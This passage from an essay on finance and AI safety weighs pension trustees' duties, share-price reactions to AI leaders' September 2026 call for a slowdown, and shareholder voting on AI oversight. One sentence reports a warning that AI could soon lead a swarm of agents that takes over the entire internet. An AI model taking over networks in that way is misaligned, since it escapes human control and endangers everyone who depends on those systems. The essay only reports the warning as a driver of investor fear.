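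Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, arguing that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on prevention, without appealing to the far future. Governments can count the lives of everyone they represent, including people who own no shares. Jones suggests studying a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research. A universal owner that counted only returns would support such a tax only if the research reduced its expected losses by more than the tax took from its holdings.

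### Is staying alive a financial interest?

A universal owner could reply that it serves people who want to live to collect their pensions. A large pension fund has members in their twenties whom it expects to pay until the 2090s, so it has more reason than most investors to care whether humanity survives until then.

A pension fund's accounts are a poor guide to how it should weigh a small chance of catastrophe. A scheme that pays a fixed income until death costs more to run when its members live longer, so an epidemic that killed many pensioners would improve its finances. No trustee would regard that as good news for the members, so trustees already know that what helps the fund can differ from what helps its members.

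The law recognises only part of this. A member who dies in a catastrophe receives no further pension, and trustees can reasonably treat the loss of every future pension as financial, but that loss is capped at the value of the pensions. The rest of the $10 million is the value of being alive, which would probably fall outside the "financial benefits" that the Supreme Court described in *Dudenhoeffer*. English trustees have more room because an exception lets them consider non-financial concerns that members share. Nearly all members would share the concern of not wanting to die, although they may disagree about whether AI threatens their lives. A measure that cost the fund 3.3% might still do too much financial harm to qualify.

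Wanting to stay alive is also a reason to want some kinds of AI sooner. In Jones's health example, AI halves an annual death rate of 1%, so a year's delay lowers an average person's chance of survival by half a percentage point. On those grounds alone, that person should accept the delay only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than half a point. The threshold would be 2 points for an older person with a 4% annual chance of dying, and only 0.05 points for a young person with a 0.1% chance. Measures that make AI safer without delaying medical research avoid this conflict.

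Trustees don't need to decide whether survival is a financial interest when a safety measure is cheap. A round of testing that costs 0.1% of the portfolio pays for itself if it lowers the chance of losing everything by 0.1 percentage points, even if the members' lives are given no value. The value of life determines whether to take measures that cost several percent of the portfolio and lower the risk by only a fraction of a percentage point. Trustees who must justify their decisions by financial returns would have to reject these measures, even if every member would gladly pay for them.

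## What happened to share prices when AI leaders called for a slowdown?

On Saturday 12 September 2026, the head of Anthropic called for AI companies to slow down so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the ..." wrote Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's owner, Elon Musk, quickly backed Amodei's call, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*.

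Amodei proposed outside evaluations, shared safety standards and internationally coordinated rules. No company said it would buy fewer chips or stop training a model. On Monday, investors had to decide how seriously to take the proposals.

### The first day of trading

Nearly all AI-related shares fell before the New York market opened. Nvidia was down more than 2% and Intel almost 6%, while Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet slipped a little, according to 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's coverage.

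By late morning, shares in AI chip makers had fallen, while shares in three of the large companies that buy the chips had risen. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a common measure of chip shares, was down almost 6%. Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%. Amazon, another buyer, was down about 1.6%.

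The split lasted until the close:

| | Change at the close, 14 September |
|---|---|
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −5.9% |
| Nvidia | −3.4% |
| Technology companies in the S&P 500 | −1.7% |
| Nasdaq composite | −0.6% |
| S&P 500 | −0.5% |
| Communication companies in the S&P 500, including Alphabet and Meta | +2.8% |
| Adobe, Intuit and Autodesk (software) | +5.3% to +7.8% |
| Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne and Zscaler (cybersecurity) | +13.3% to +16.8% |

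The figures for Nvidia, the software companies and the two broad indexes come from the Associated Press's closing report by Choe (2026), *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*. Those for the chip index come from TheStreet Pro's *US Equity Markets Bend But Don't Break*, those for the two sectors from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026), and those for the cybersecurity shares from 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 35 Points as Rate-Hike Odds Take Center Stage* (2026).

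Markets with many chip companies did worse. South Korea's Kospi index lost 3.3%, with SK Hynix down more than 6% and Samsung more than 4%. In Europe, the chip maker Infineon fell 7.7%, and two smaller chip-industry suppliers, Soitec and Aixtron, fell 12.6% and 11.2%, according to the Chinese business report *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股* (第一财经, 2026). An investor who had moved money from American to Asian shares to reduce their exposure to AI would have lost more that day.

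The household with $125,000 in an index fund would lose about $600 from a 0.48% fall. Nvidia accounts for more than two fifths of that loss, based on the June weights of Vanguard's fund. More S&P 500 stocks rose than fell.

### Why chip makers fell and their customers rose

Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson told Roytburg that a slowdown would hurt the companies that sell AI infrastructure far more than the hyperscalers that buy it. If AI improves more slowly, Microsoft, Amazon and Google can stop adding data centres and keep earning money from those they have. Luria compares this with what happened after the pandemic, when Amazon's cash flow surged because it built fewer warehouses and kept using the ones it had.

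An index investor owns both sides, so a rise in Alphabet's shares does not show that the portfolio gains. Suppose the hyperscalers cancel $100 billion of chip orders. The chip makers would have kept $60 billion as profit and spent $40 billion on making the chips. The result for an owner of both depends on what the chips would have earned for the hyperscalers as a group:

| What the chips would have earned | Hyperscalers' gain from cancelling | Chip makers' loss | Result for an owner of both |
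|---|---|---|---|
| $120 billion | −$20 billion | −$60 billion | −$80 billion |
| $70 billion | +$30 billion | −$60 billion | −$30 billion |
| $30 billion | +$70 billion | −$60 billion | +$10 billion |

In the middle row, hyperscaler shares should rise, but the portfolio still loses value. The investor gains only if the chips would have earned less than the $40 billion they cost to make, because the rest of their price goes to other companies in the portfolio.

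The outcome in the bottom row could occur in a race, where hyperscalers buy chips partly to win customers from one another and none wants to be the only one to cancel orders. Luria similarly thinks AI developers will either all race or all agree to slow down.

Meta's gain has another possible explanation. The technology analyst Dan Ives argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers could catch up. Neither company was publicly traded in September, so any business that Meta took from them would have been a net gain for an index investor. Now that Anthropic is listed, a loss on its shares would offset some of that gain.

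Software companies' shares had fallen earlier because investors feared competition from AI, so slower AI was good news for them. The movement in cybersecurity shares is harder to interpret. Charu Chanana, a strategist at Saxo quoted by 赵, expected new safeguards to bring more investment in security and AI monitoring tools. Investors may also have concluded from Amodei's warnings that companies would soon face more attacks.

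By a rough calculation, these gains offset a bit less than a third of the losses from chip makers. Suppose chip makers were 15% of the portfolio and fell 4.5% on average, less than the chip index did, because Nvidia, the largest, fell less than most. That would have taken almost 0.7% off the portfolio. Since the market fell by only 0.48%, the other 85% must have risen by about 0.2% on average. It would have needed to rise by 0.8% for the portfolio to break even.

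### How much of the fall was about the slowdown?

Investors were also worried about oil prices and interest rates that Monday. Brent crude came close to $110 a barrel after an attack on a Saudi pipeline. The yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 5% for the first time in almost three years, which matters for shares because higher yields make future profits worth less today. Traders put the chance of a Federal Reserve rate rise that Wednesday at about 90%.

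Oil closed up only 1%, and the ten-year yield rose from 4.96% to 4.98%, so I doubt they explain much of the day's fall in chip shares. They could easily explain the fall in the whole market, though.

 

The S&P 500 fell another 0.52% on Tuesday, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.5% as Tech Leads Broad Market Retreat* (2026) attributes to the expected rate rise. If oil and interest rates would have lowered the market by 0.5% on Monday anyway, the call for a slowdown cost a diversified investor nothing.

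The gap between chip makers and software companies is better evidence. Rising yields usually hurt both, because investors value both for profits that are years away, but one group fell sharply and the other rose. So the call probably changed what investors thought each group was worth, even if its effect on the total is unclear.

Some individual moves have other explanations too. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, lost 10.7% in Tokyo, but Altman had also said that weekend that OpenAI would probably not list until 2027, which delays SoftBank's chance to sell shares on the open market. Nvidia had already fallen about 5% over the four trading days before the call. Its shares gained 8.7% on 27 August after it forecast revenue growth of about 70%, which was more than twice the size of their move after three AI leaders asked for a slowdown.

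The essay also said both that AI companies should be more careful and that AI was more dangerous than many investors had thought. Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. An investor who believed this might sell shares because of the danger, even if she thought a slowdown would be good for her portfolio. We therefore can't tell from the day's prices how much investors were reacting to the prospect of more caution and how much to fear of what would happen without it.

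### Prices when nobody expects a slowdown

Many investors thought a real slowdown was unlikely. Deutsche Bank found it "difficult to imagine firms voluntarily stepping back" while their rivals pushed ahead. Luria said the labs were "not actually slowing down" until they announced a halt to training. President Trump rejected the call on Monday and later told a conference that the danger was a hoax, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026).

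The brokerage Bernstein gave another reason for calm, according to *全球芯片、AI股齐跌* (2026), a report by the Chinese outlet Caixin (财新网). Bernstein said that a slowdown is not a pause, and that demand for AI chips now comes more from running models than from training them. A company can therefore delay its next model and still need more chips to serve customers of the current one.

Doubts like these make the price change hard to use. If investors dismiss an announcement, prices hardly move, however much the policy would cost. Roughly,

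price change = change in probability × effect if it happens

Suppose the call caused the whole 0.48% fall. If it raised the probability of a slowdown by 50 percentage points, investors thought a slowdown would cost the portfolio about 1%. If it raised the probability by only 5 points, they thought a slowdown would cost almost 10%. The same price change therefore fits both a slowdown that would be cheap insurance against a serious catastrophe and one that would be very expensive.

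The benefits of a slowdown are even harder to find in share prices. Share prices leave out the value people place on staying alive, so a slowdown that lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points would add only about 0.1% to an index fund, far too little to notice on a day when the market moves by 0.5% for other reasons. Share prices also leave out the benefit to a claims clerk of keeping her job.

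### Other days when AI news moved the market

Chip shares have also fallen on news of faster progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that rivalled the best American ones, and on 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion. The S&P 500 fell 1.5%, mostly because of Nvidia, while the Dow Jones, in which Nvidia has little weight, rose.

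Investors feared that cheaper AI would need fewer chips. Nvidia regained almost 9% the next day, and by September 2026 it was worth $5.08 trillion, up from about $2.9 trillion after the fall. DeepSeek did not stop companies from buying chips, so the first day's prices were a poor forecast.

The same fear returned in July 2026, when the Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K3. On 17 July the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC fell 7.3% and Nvidia 2.2%, while the S&P 500 lost 1% (Choe, 2026, *The sell-off for AI stars worsens, while oil prices keep jumping*). Chip shares had already been under pressure for weeks, and oil prices were rising because of the war with Iran.

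Software companies' shares fell in February 2026, after Anthropic released tools that let its Claude models do legal and other office work. On 3 February, shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases, fell about 16%, while the S&P 500 fell 0.8%.

| Day | News | Some of the losers | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | A cheap, capable model from DeepSeek | Nvidia −17% | −1.5% |
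| 3 February 2026 | AI tools for office work | Thomson Reuters about −16% | −0.8% |
| 17 July 2026 | Another low-cost Chinese model | TSMC −7.3% | −1.0% |
| 14 September 2026 | AI leaders call for a slowdown | Chip index −5.9% | −0.5% |

The market's fall on 14 September was the smallest of the four. It was also smaller than the S&P 500's 1.2% fall on 22 October. AsiaOne's *Sharp drops for AI stocks overwhelm markets worldwide as oil prices jump* (2026) reports that this was the index's worst day since July, with AI shares dropping again and the Nasdaq composite losing 2.6%. The comparison could give some comfort to investors who feared that talk of caution would set off the crash that central banks worry about, although an actual halt might affect prices differently.

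The table includes these days because shares fell on them, so it doesn't show that the market dislikes all news about AI, whether the news is about faster, cheaper or slower AI. Good news about AI tends to come in smaller pieces, such as a strong sales forecast, and few people remember those days as AI events.

The comparison does give some evidence about y, the effect of caution on other companies. Software shares fell in February, when AI became more capable, and rose in September, when AI companies talked of slowing down, as one would expect if software companies gain from slower AI progress. Chip shares are a worse guide because they depend on how many chips people expect companies to buy, which can fall even when AI is moving faster. They fell both when AI seemed likely to get cheaper and when it seemed likely to slow down.

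### What event studies can and cannot measure

Economists try to make this kind of evidence more reliable with event studies. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, and then see how far it departs from that pattern around an event. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual return when the market is flat, and β is how much the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%. If Nvidia's β were 1.7 and its α close to zero, a 0.48% fall in the market would normally come with a 0.8% fall in Nvidia. Nvidia fell 3.4% on 14 September, so its abnormal return would be about −2.5%.

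Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, studied how American shares reacted to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They ranked listed companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could affect. Over the following two weeks, shares in the most exposed companies returned about 0.4 percentage points more per day than shares in the least exposed, or roughly 4 points in total. Investors seem to have expected shareholders to benefit from AI making these companies' workers more productive or replacing some of them. The effect varied widely between companies and industries.

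This supports the argument that y is negative, since it suggests that many companies outside the AI industry would lose if caution delayed the tools they hope to use. The February sell-off suggests the opposite for companies whose products AI can replace. Both can be true, because AI can lower a company's wage bill and also take its customers.

However, the method compares some companies with others, so it doesn't measure changes in the value of the whole market, which matter most to a diversified investor. If ChatGPT had made every company 5% more valuable, the gap between the exposed and unexposed companies would have been the same.

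Bond yields avoid that problem because they reflect expectations for the whole economy. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so yields should rise if investors come to expect an AI boom. Yields should also rise if investors come to expect extinction, because savings would then be of no use.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields on ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected government bonds and corporate bonds fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the paper's economic model, this means the releases led investors to expect slower growth, or to see less chance of an extreme outcome, good or bad.

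That result is surprising, and the sample is small. Yields also respond to inflation, government borrowing and central banks, and there is plenty of news about these over several weeks. Investors also partly anticipate model releases. If they had expected something better, even a very capable model could be bad news about AI progress, and yields would fall for that reason.

For a fund that owns bonds as well as shares, the effect could still matter. A fall of 0.1 percentage points in yields raises the price of a typical ten-year bond by about 0.8%, so a fund with 40% of its money in such bonds would gain about 0.3%. On 14 September yields rose slightly instead, but oil was above $100 and a rate rise was expected within two days, so the increase in yields should not be attributed to AI.

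## What do large investors ask of AI companies?

Large investors mostly ask AI companies to explain how they govern AI, and hardly ever to build it faster or slower. In October 2026, a month after Amodei called for a slowdown, a coalition of investors with more than $11 trillion in assets published joint expectations. According to Caldecott, the investors want companies to publish their AI principles and policies, show that they follow those policies, have their boards oversee AI, and assess its impact. The coalition took no position on questions that divide investors, such as who should bear the cost when AI displaces human work.

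Some of these requests go back at least to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *2024 investor statement ethical AI* (2024), whose signatories asked how companies apply AI principles to particular products and how they check the effects on human rights. The Alliance, a non-profit that ranks large companies, coordinates a coalition that had 64 investors with $11.3 trillion by November 2025. In the coalition's first phase, from 2022 to 2024, 19 of the 44 companies it approached published AI principles, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *2025 AI CIC Progress Report* (2025). Some of them would probably have done so anyway after ChatGPT came out, and a company can publish principles without delaying any product.

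Investors outside the coalition want much the same. In late 2025, stewardship leaders at institutions with $55 trillion in assets told the accounting firm EY that they wanted boards to explain who oversees AI, what directors know about it and who is accountable, according to EY's *Five ways boards can respond to investor expectations on AI*. But only 12% of companies disclose policies to ensure human oversight of AI systems, and 7% report assessing AI's impact on human rights, according to Portfolio Adviser's *Boards talking AI but not governing it*.

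### What a universal owner asks

Railpen explicitly reasons as a universal owner. It says that improving its own stewardship will not be enough to bring the change universal owners need, and it encourages other investors to adopt its methods and press governments for responsible AI policy.

Its framework for judging companies covers governance, strategy, risk management and public reporting. An investor can use it to check whether a company's board oversees AI and whether the company has identified the risks and consults the people affected. The framework applies to companies that use AI as well as those that develop it. But an AI developer could do well in all four areas and still race its competitors, because the framework does not compare the developer's pace with the pace that would suit the investor's whole portfolio.

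Railpen concentrates on short- and medium-term risks because it considers AI's long-term capabilities and risks virtually unknown. That is a reasonable place for a pension fund to start, but many of these risks would worry any shareholder. For example, Railpen cites a €15 million fine that OpenAI received for mishandling personal data, which someone who owned only OpenAI would also want to avoid. The case for universal ownership depends on harm to other companies, and much of that harm lies in the longer term, which Railpen has promised to monitor.

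*The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) draws on six roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries and on 60 interviews. It examines what real-world aims investors could pursue, what actions they could take, and what would help them. It argues that investors could play a larger part than the field of AI governance has so far given them.

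Most participants worked in stewardship teams for listed shares, so their main tools were votes and meetings with listed companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were still private at the time, so an index fund could not vote at those companies, though it could question Microsoft or Amazon about their investments in AI developers.

### Fifteen questions that divide investors

At a large investor conference in October, Caldecott heard many calls for AI policies and closer oversight, but very little about what the policies should say. His project, Silicon Boundaries, published a research note that month to help investors work out their own views. It lists fifteen questions on which reasonable investors might disagree:

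- five about the most advanced AI, including whether to slow progress and whether developers should submit to independent audits;
- three about power, such as whether competition authorities should stop a few alliances of AI labs and cloud providers from dominating the industry;
- seven about how people use AI, including military work and whether developers need creators' consent to train on their work.

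Each question has two possible answers, which allows 32,768 sets of beliefs. An investor's answers tend to follow from the risk that worries them most, so the note describes seven typical positions. Two of them, "safety first" and "capital discipline", came up earlier. A "growth first" investor fears moving too slowly and missing the benefits, while a "security first" investor fears that a rival power will gain a decisive lead. A "fairness first" investor worries most about present harm to workers, children and communities near data centres. A "power spread" investor is concerned about control by a few companies or states, and a "self-reliance" investor about dependence on foreign technology.

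These positions help explain the October statement. A growth-first fund and a safety-first fund can both ask a company to show that its board understands AI, but they could not agree on how fast AI should advance. A coalition of dozens of investors will therefore tend to ask for oversight, even if many of its members have strong views on speed.

Silicon Boundaries also treats too little AI as a risk. If companies use less AI than society could safely absorb, people miss out on benefits and investors lose money on data centres built for heavier use. If companies use more, the harm outweighs the benefits. Society can raise the amount it can safely absorb by training people and regulating AI well, so an investor worried about social harm does not have to ask for slower AI. The project's four scenarios separate investment losses from social harm, so a fund can say which it fears more.

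### How shareholders have voted

Votes are better evidence than statements, because a fund that votes has to choose between a company's management and its critics. In *Investor Views on AI Oversight* (2025), Stewart and Meng examined 15 shareholder proposals on AI at American companies between December 2023 and February 2025. Twelve were at Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. The table shows seven of the 15. The third column leaves out votes by founders, executives, directors and strategic investors.

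| Request | Support | Support without insiders | BlackRock | Norway's fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: report on AI misinformation | 17% | 54% | Against | For |
| Alphabet: human rights review of AI-targeted advertising | 19% | 48% | For | For |
| Netflix: report on use and oversight of AI | 43% | 43% | Against | For |
| Apple: report on use of AI and ethical guidelines | 38% | 38% | Against | For |
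| Microsoft: report on sources of AI training data | 36% | 36% | Against | Against |
| Chipotle: report on how automation affects its workforce | 19% | 19% | Against | Against |
| Amazon: board committee on AI and human rights | 10% | 11% | Against | Against |

BlackRock supported one of the 15 proposals, Vanguard and State Street supported none, and Norway's sovereign wealth fund supported nine. Independent shareholders gave the proposals 30% support on average, almost twice what they gave environmental and social proposals in general.

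The three big American managers can decide close votes. They own about 20% of the shares in large American companies, according to Financial Planning's *Big three money managers cut support for climate proposals*. If they owned the same share of Netflix, their votes would have lifted support there from 43% to over 60%.

Funds that voted against these proposals usually said the company's existing policies were adequate or the request was too prescriptive. None said AI was unimportant. Schroders opposed the Chipotle proposal partly because it saw no material near-term risk to the workforce from AI and automation. That proposal came closest to addressing displaced workers, but shareholders had asked only for a report on the principles Chipotle applies, not for less automation.

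Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Part of the fall reflects which proposals came to a vote. Support for requests for a report on AI training data stayed at about 12% at Alphabet and 10% at Meta in both 2025 and 2026. But support for comparable proposals has dropped too. A request for a report on AI misinformation won 18% at Alphabet in 2024, and a similar one won 9% in 2026.

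Norway's fund has remained selective about which proposals it supports. In 2026 it backed five of ten shareholder proposals at Meta, including one to assess how AI affects data privacy (The Next Web, *Norway's $2.3 trillion wealth fund objects to John Elkann's reappointment*). It also supported more openness about the risks of governments using Alphabet's cloud and AI, against the wishes of Alphabet's management (Fortune, *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*, 2026). But in late 2025 it sided with Microsoft against a proposal on human rights checks (Skjeseth, *Norway*, 2025).

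None of the 15 early proposals asked for slower development, and neither did any of the ten that Alphabet's shareholders voted on in 2026. Glass Lewis describes no such proposal at Amazon or Meta. The closest were requests for reports on how the companies would meet their climate goals while AI and data centres use more energy. Even then, Andrea Ranger of Trillium Asset Management, one of the sponsors, wanted a strategy that "preserves both climate goals and leadership in the AI economy" (Insurance Journal's *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals*, 2026). Large investors have therefore not voted against a slowdown at these companies, because no proposal has asked for one.

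### Do founders' votes explain the silence?

Founders control 60.8% of the votes at Meta and 52.9% at Alphabet, according to Glass Lewis, although they own less than a fifth of either company's economic value. A fund might therefore decide that asking either company to develop AI more slowly is a waste of time.

The data company sec-api.io estimated how Alphabet's 2026 votes would have gone without the founders' special shares, which carry ten votes each. It assumed that insiders cast all the votes from those shares with the board, then subtracted them (*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, 2026).

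| Request to Alphabet | Official support | Estimate without special shares |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for every share | 31% | 96% |
| Report on oversight of AI training data | 12% | 38% |
| Report on AI misinformation | 9% | 29% |
| Report on climate goals and data centres | 7% | 23% |
| Report on handling of user and cloud data | 6% | 19% |
| Make the audit committee responsible for AI | 4% | 12% |
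| Report on water use and AI | 2% | 5% |

The founders' shares make support for the AI proposals look much weaker than it is, but all the proposals would have failed even without those shares. Almost every outside shareholder voted for equal voting rights, though that proposal had no chance of passing, which is a reason to doubt that investors stay quiet because they expect to lose. Microsoft has no controlling founder, and its shareholders have not voted on a proposal about the pace of AI development in these years either.

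In September 2026, some of the people who control AI companies called for a slowdown. Musk had already backed Amodei's call, so an investor in SpaceX could have endorsed it without outvoting him. Large investors had an obvious chance to support a slowdown in their October statement, but they left it out.

Founders' control may still discourage investors from doing the expensive research needed for a serious proposal on the pace of AI development. Deciding how long a developer should test a model takes a lot of research, unlike voting for equal voting rights.

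### Politics, law and the Atlantic

American and European managers own many of the same AI companies but vote very differently. On the 15 proposals that Stewart and Meng studied, 20 American managers gave 30% support on average and 15 European managers gave 77%. If votes depended only on what was good for the portfolio, the gap should be much smaller.

Political pressure is probably one reason American asset managers have reduced their support for environmental and social proposals. Republican politicians have campaigned against sustainable investing. American managers' support for the better-supported proposals fell by 11 percentage points over three years to 31%, while European managers' support fell by only 3 points to 91%, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Sustainability* (2026). The ten largest American managers reduced their support most in 2024, and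 the next ten did so in 2025. Support from American funds that market themselves as sustainable hardly changed, which suggests that client demand also matters.

The law also differs between Europe and the United States. *AI Stewardship In Motion* (2026) credits Europe's lead partly to broader views of fiduciary duty and partly to the EU's AI Act, which has made AI governance a legal requirement. US companies can refuse to put some shareholder proposals to a vote, including many about ordinary business, and a proposal to delay a particular model might well count as one of these. The US Securities and Exchange Commission used to review such refusals, and in 2025 it agreed with only five of Amazon's twelve. It stopped routine reviews for the 2026 season, and none of the seven proposals that Amazon wanted to exclude reached a vote.

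These pressures explain why American managers support fewer requests for oversight. They explain less well why nobody asks about the pace of AI development, because European managers face less pressure and do not ask either. Railpen, L&G and Norway's fund have all published detailed expectations on AI, which focus on responsible governance.

### Are managers protecting their fees?

A manager that charges a percentage of assets earns more when share prices rise, so it might not want to slow the AI companies behind the boom. Its clients also want their shares to be worth more, so the fees give the manager the same interest as its clients, but a weaker one.

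Fund managers have a reason to do too little stewardship, whether it would speed AI up or slow it down, because their fees give them only a small share of what their clients gain. Suppose a manager charges clients 0.05% of their holdings each year and spends $5 million persuading AI companies to test their models better. If this adds $1 billion to the clients' holdings, they gain 200 times what the campaign cost, but the manager collects only an extra $500,000 a year and needs ten years to recover its spending.

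Timing can still bias the manager towards speed. A slowdown that lowers share prices reduces this year's fees, while avoiding a disaster in 2040 helps the manager only if it still has the clients then. The manager could also lose business by taking a side. If it offends a client with $10 billion and the client leaves, it loses $5 million a year in fees, as much as the whole campaign cost.

Fees cannot be the main explanation, however, because investors that don't earn them also ask mostly about governance. These include Railpen, which puts its profits towards paying members' pensions, and Norway's fund, which does not have to compete for clients.

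### Uncertainty, or a real interest in speed?

Asking for information can be a sensible first step when a fund does not know whether a slowdown would help. Suppose it sees an even chance that a six-month delay would add 2% to its portfolio or cost it 3%. On average, the delay would lose 0.5%, so the fund does not ask for it. If the fund could first learn which outcome to expect, it could support the delay only when it helped, and would gain 1% on average.

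Uncertainty fits Railpen's stated reasoning and Gosling's double test, since few funds could show that a slower pace would be profitable or that they could bring it about. But investors mostly ask for information that would not settle whether a slower pace is profitable. A fund could not judge from a report on misinformation or water use whether six more months of testing was worth the cost. It would need to know how often tests find dangerous behaviour, how much of it the developer can fix, how long the fixes take, and what the developer would do if a rival released its model first.

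Habit probably also affects what large investors ask for. Norway's fund does not support proposals that it considers too prescriptive about a company's strategy, and BlackRock objected to the Chipotle proposal on similar grounds, although the proposal asked only for a report. Managers who consider a request for a report too intrusive are unlikely to tell an AI developer when to release its next model.

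Investors' behavior is also consistent with a real interest in faster AI. AI companies make up a large share of their portfolios, many of the other companies they own hope to save money with AI, and few funds have moved far from the index. A fund that wants AI quickly can still vote for more oversight, because the reports these votes call for are inexpensive and seldom delay anything. How a fund votes on oversight is therefore weak evidence of whether it wants caution or speed.

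Uncertainty and the habit of leaving strategy to boards seem to best explain why large investors say nothing about the pace of AI development, because both apply to American and European investors, whether or not they charge fees. A preference for faster AI is harder to rule out, because it would also apply to all of them, and a fund that wanted faster AI would have no need to say so while companies were already racing.

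### A vote that would tell the explanations apart

A shareholder proposal at Microsoft, where no founder can block it, would be a useful test. It would ask the company to state the conditions under which it would delay a model. Funds that dislike prescriptive requests could still support it, because shareholders would not be choosing the pace themselves. The vote would be most informative if funds also published their reasons and the share of their portfolio in AI.

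If funds vote mainly on their interest in speed, those with more invested in AI should oppose the proposal more often than others in the same country. If politics matters more, American and European funds with similar portfolios should vote differently. A manager worried about its fees might vote against the proposal while clients who vote their own shares support it. Uncertain funds should change their minds when they see good evidence, such as figures from several developers on how many serious faults they found in each extra month of testing.

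Investors could also answer anonymously. Silicon Boundaries has an online tool that takes about five minutes and includes a question on whether to slow AI progress. If many managers said anonymously that AI should slow down but didn't say so in public, the likely reason would be pressure from clients or politicians. Their public silence would be easier to explain if most of them favoured speed, since they would have no reason to ask for a slowdown.
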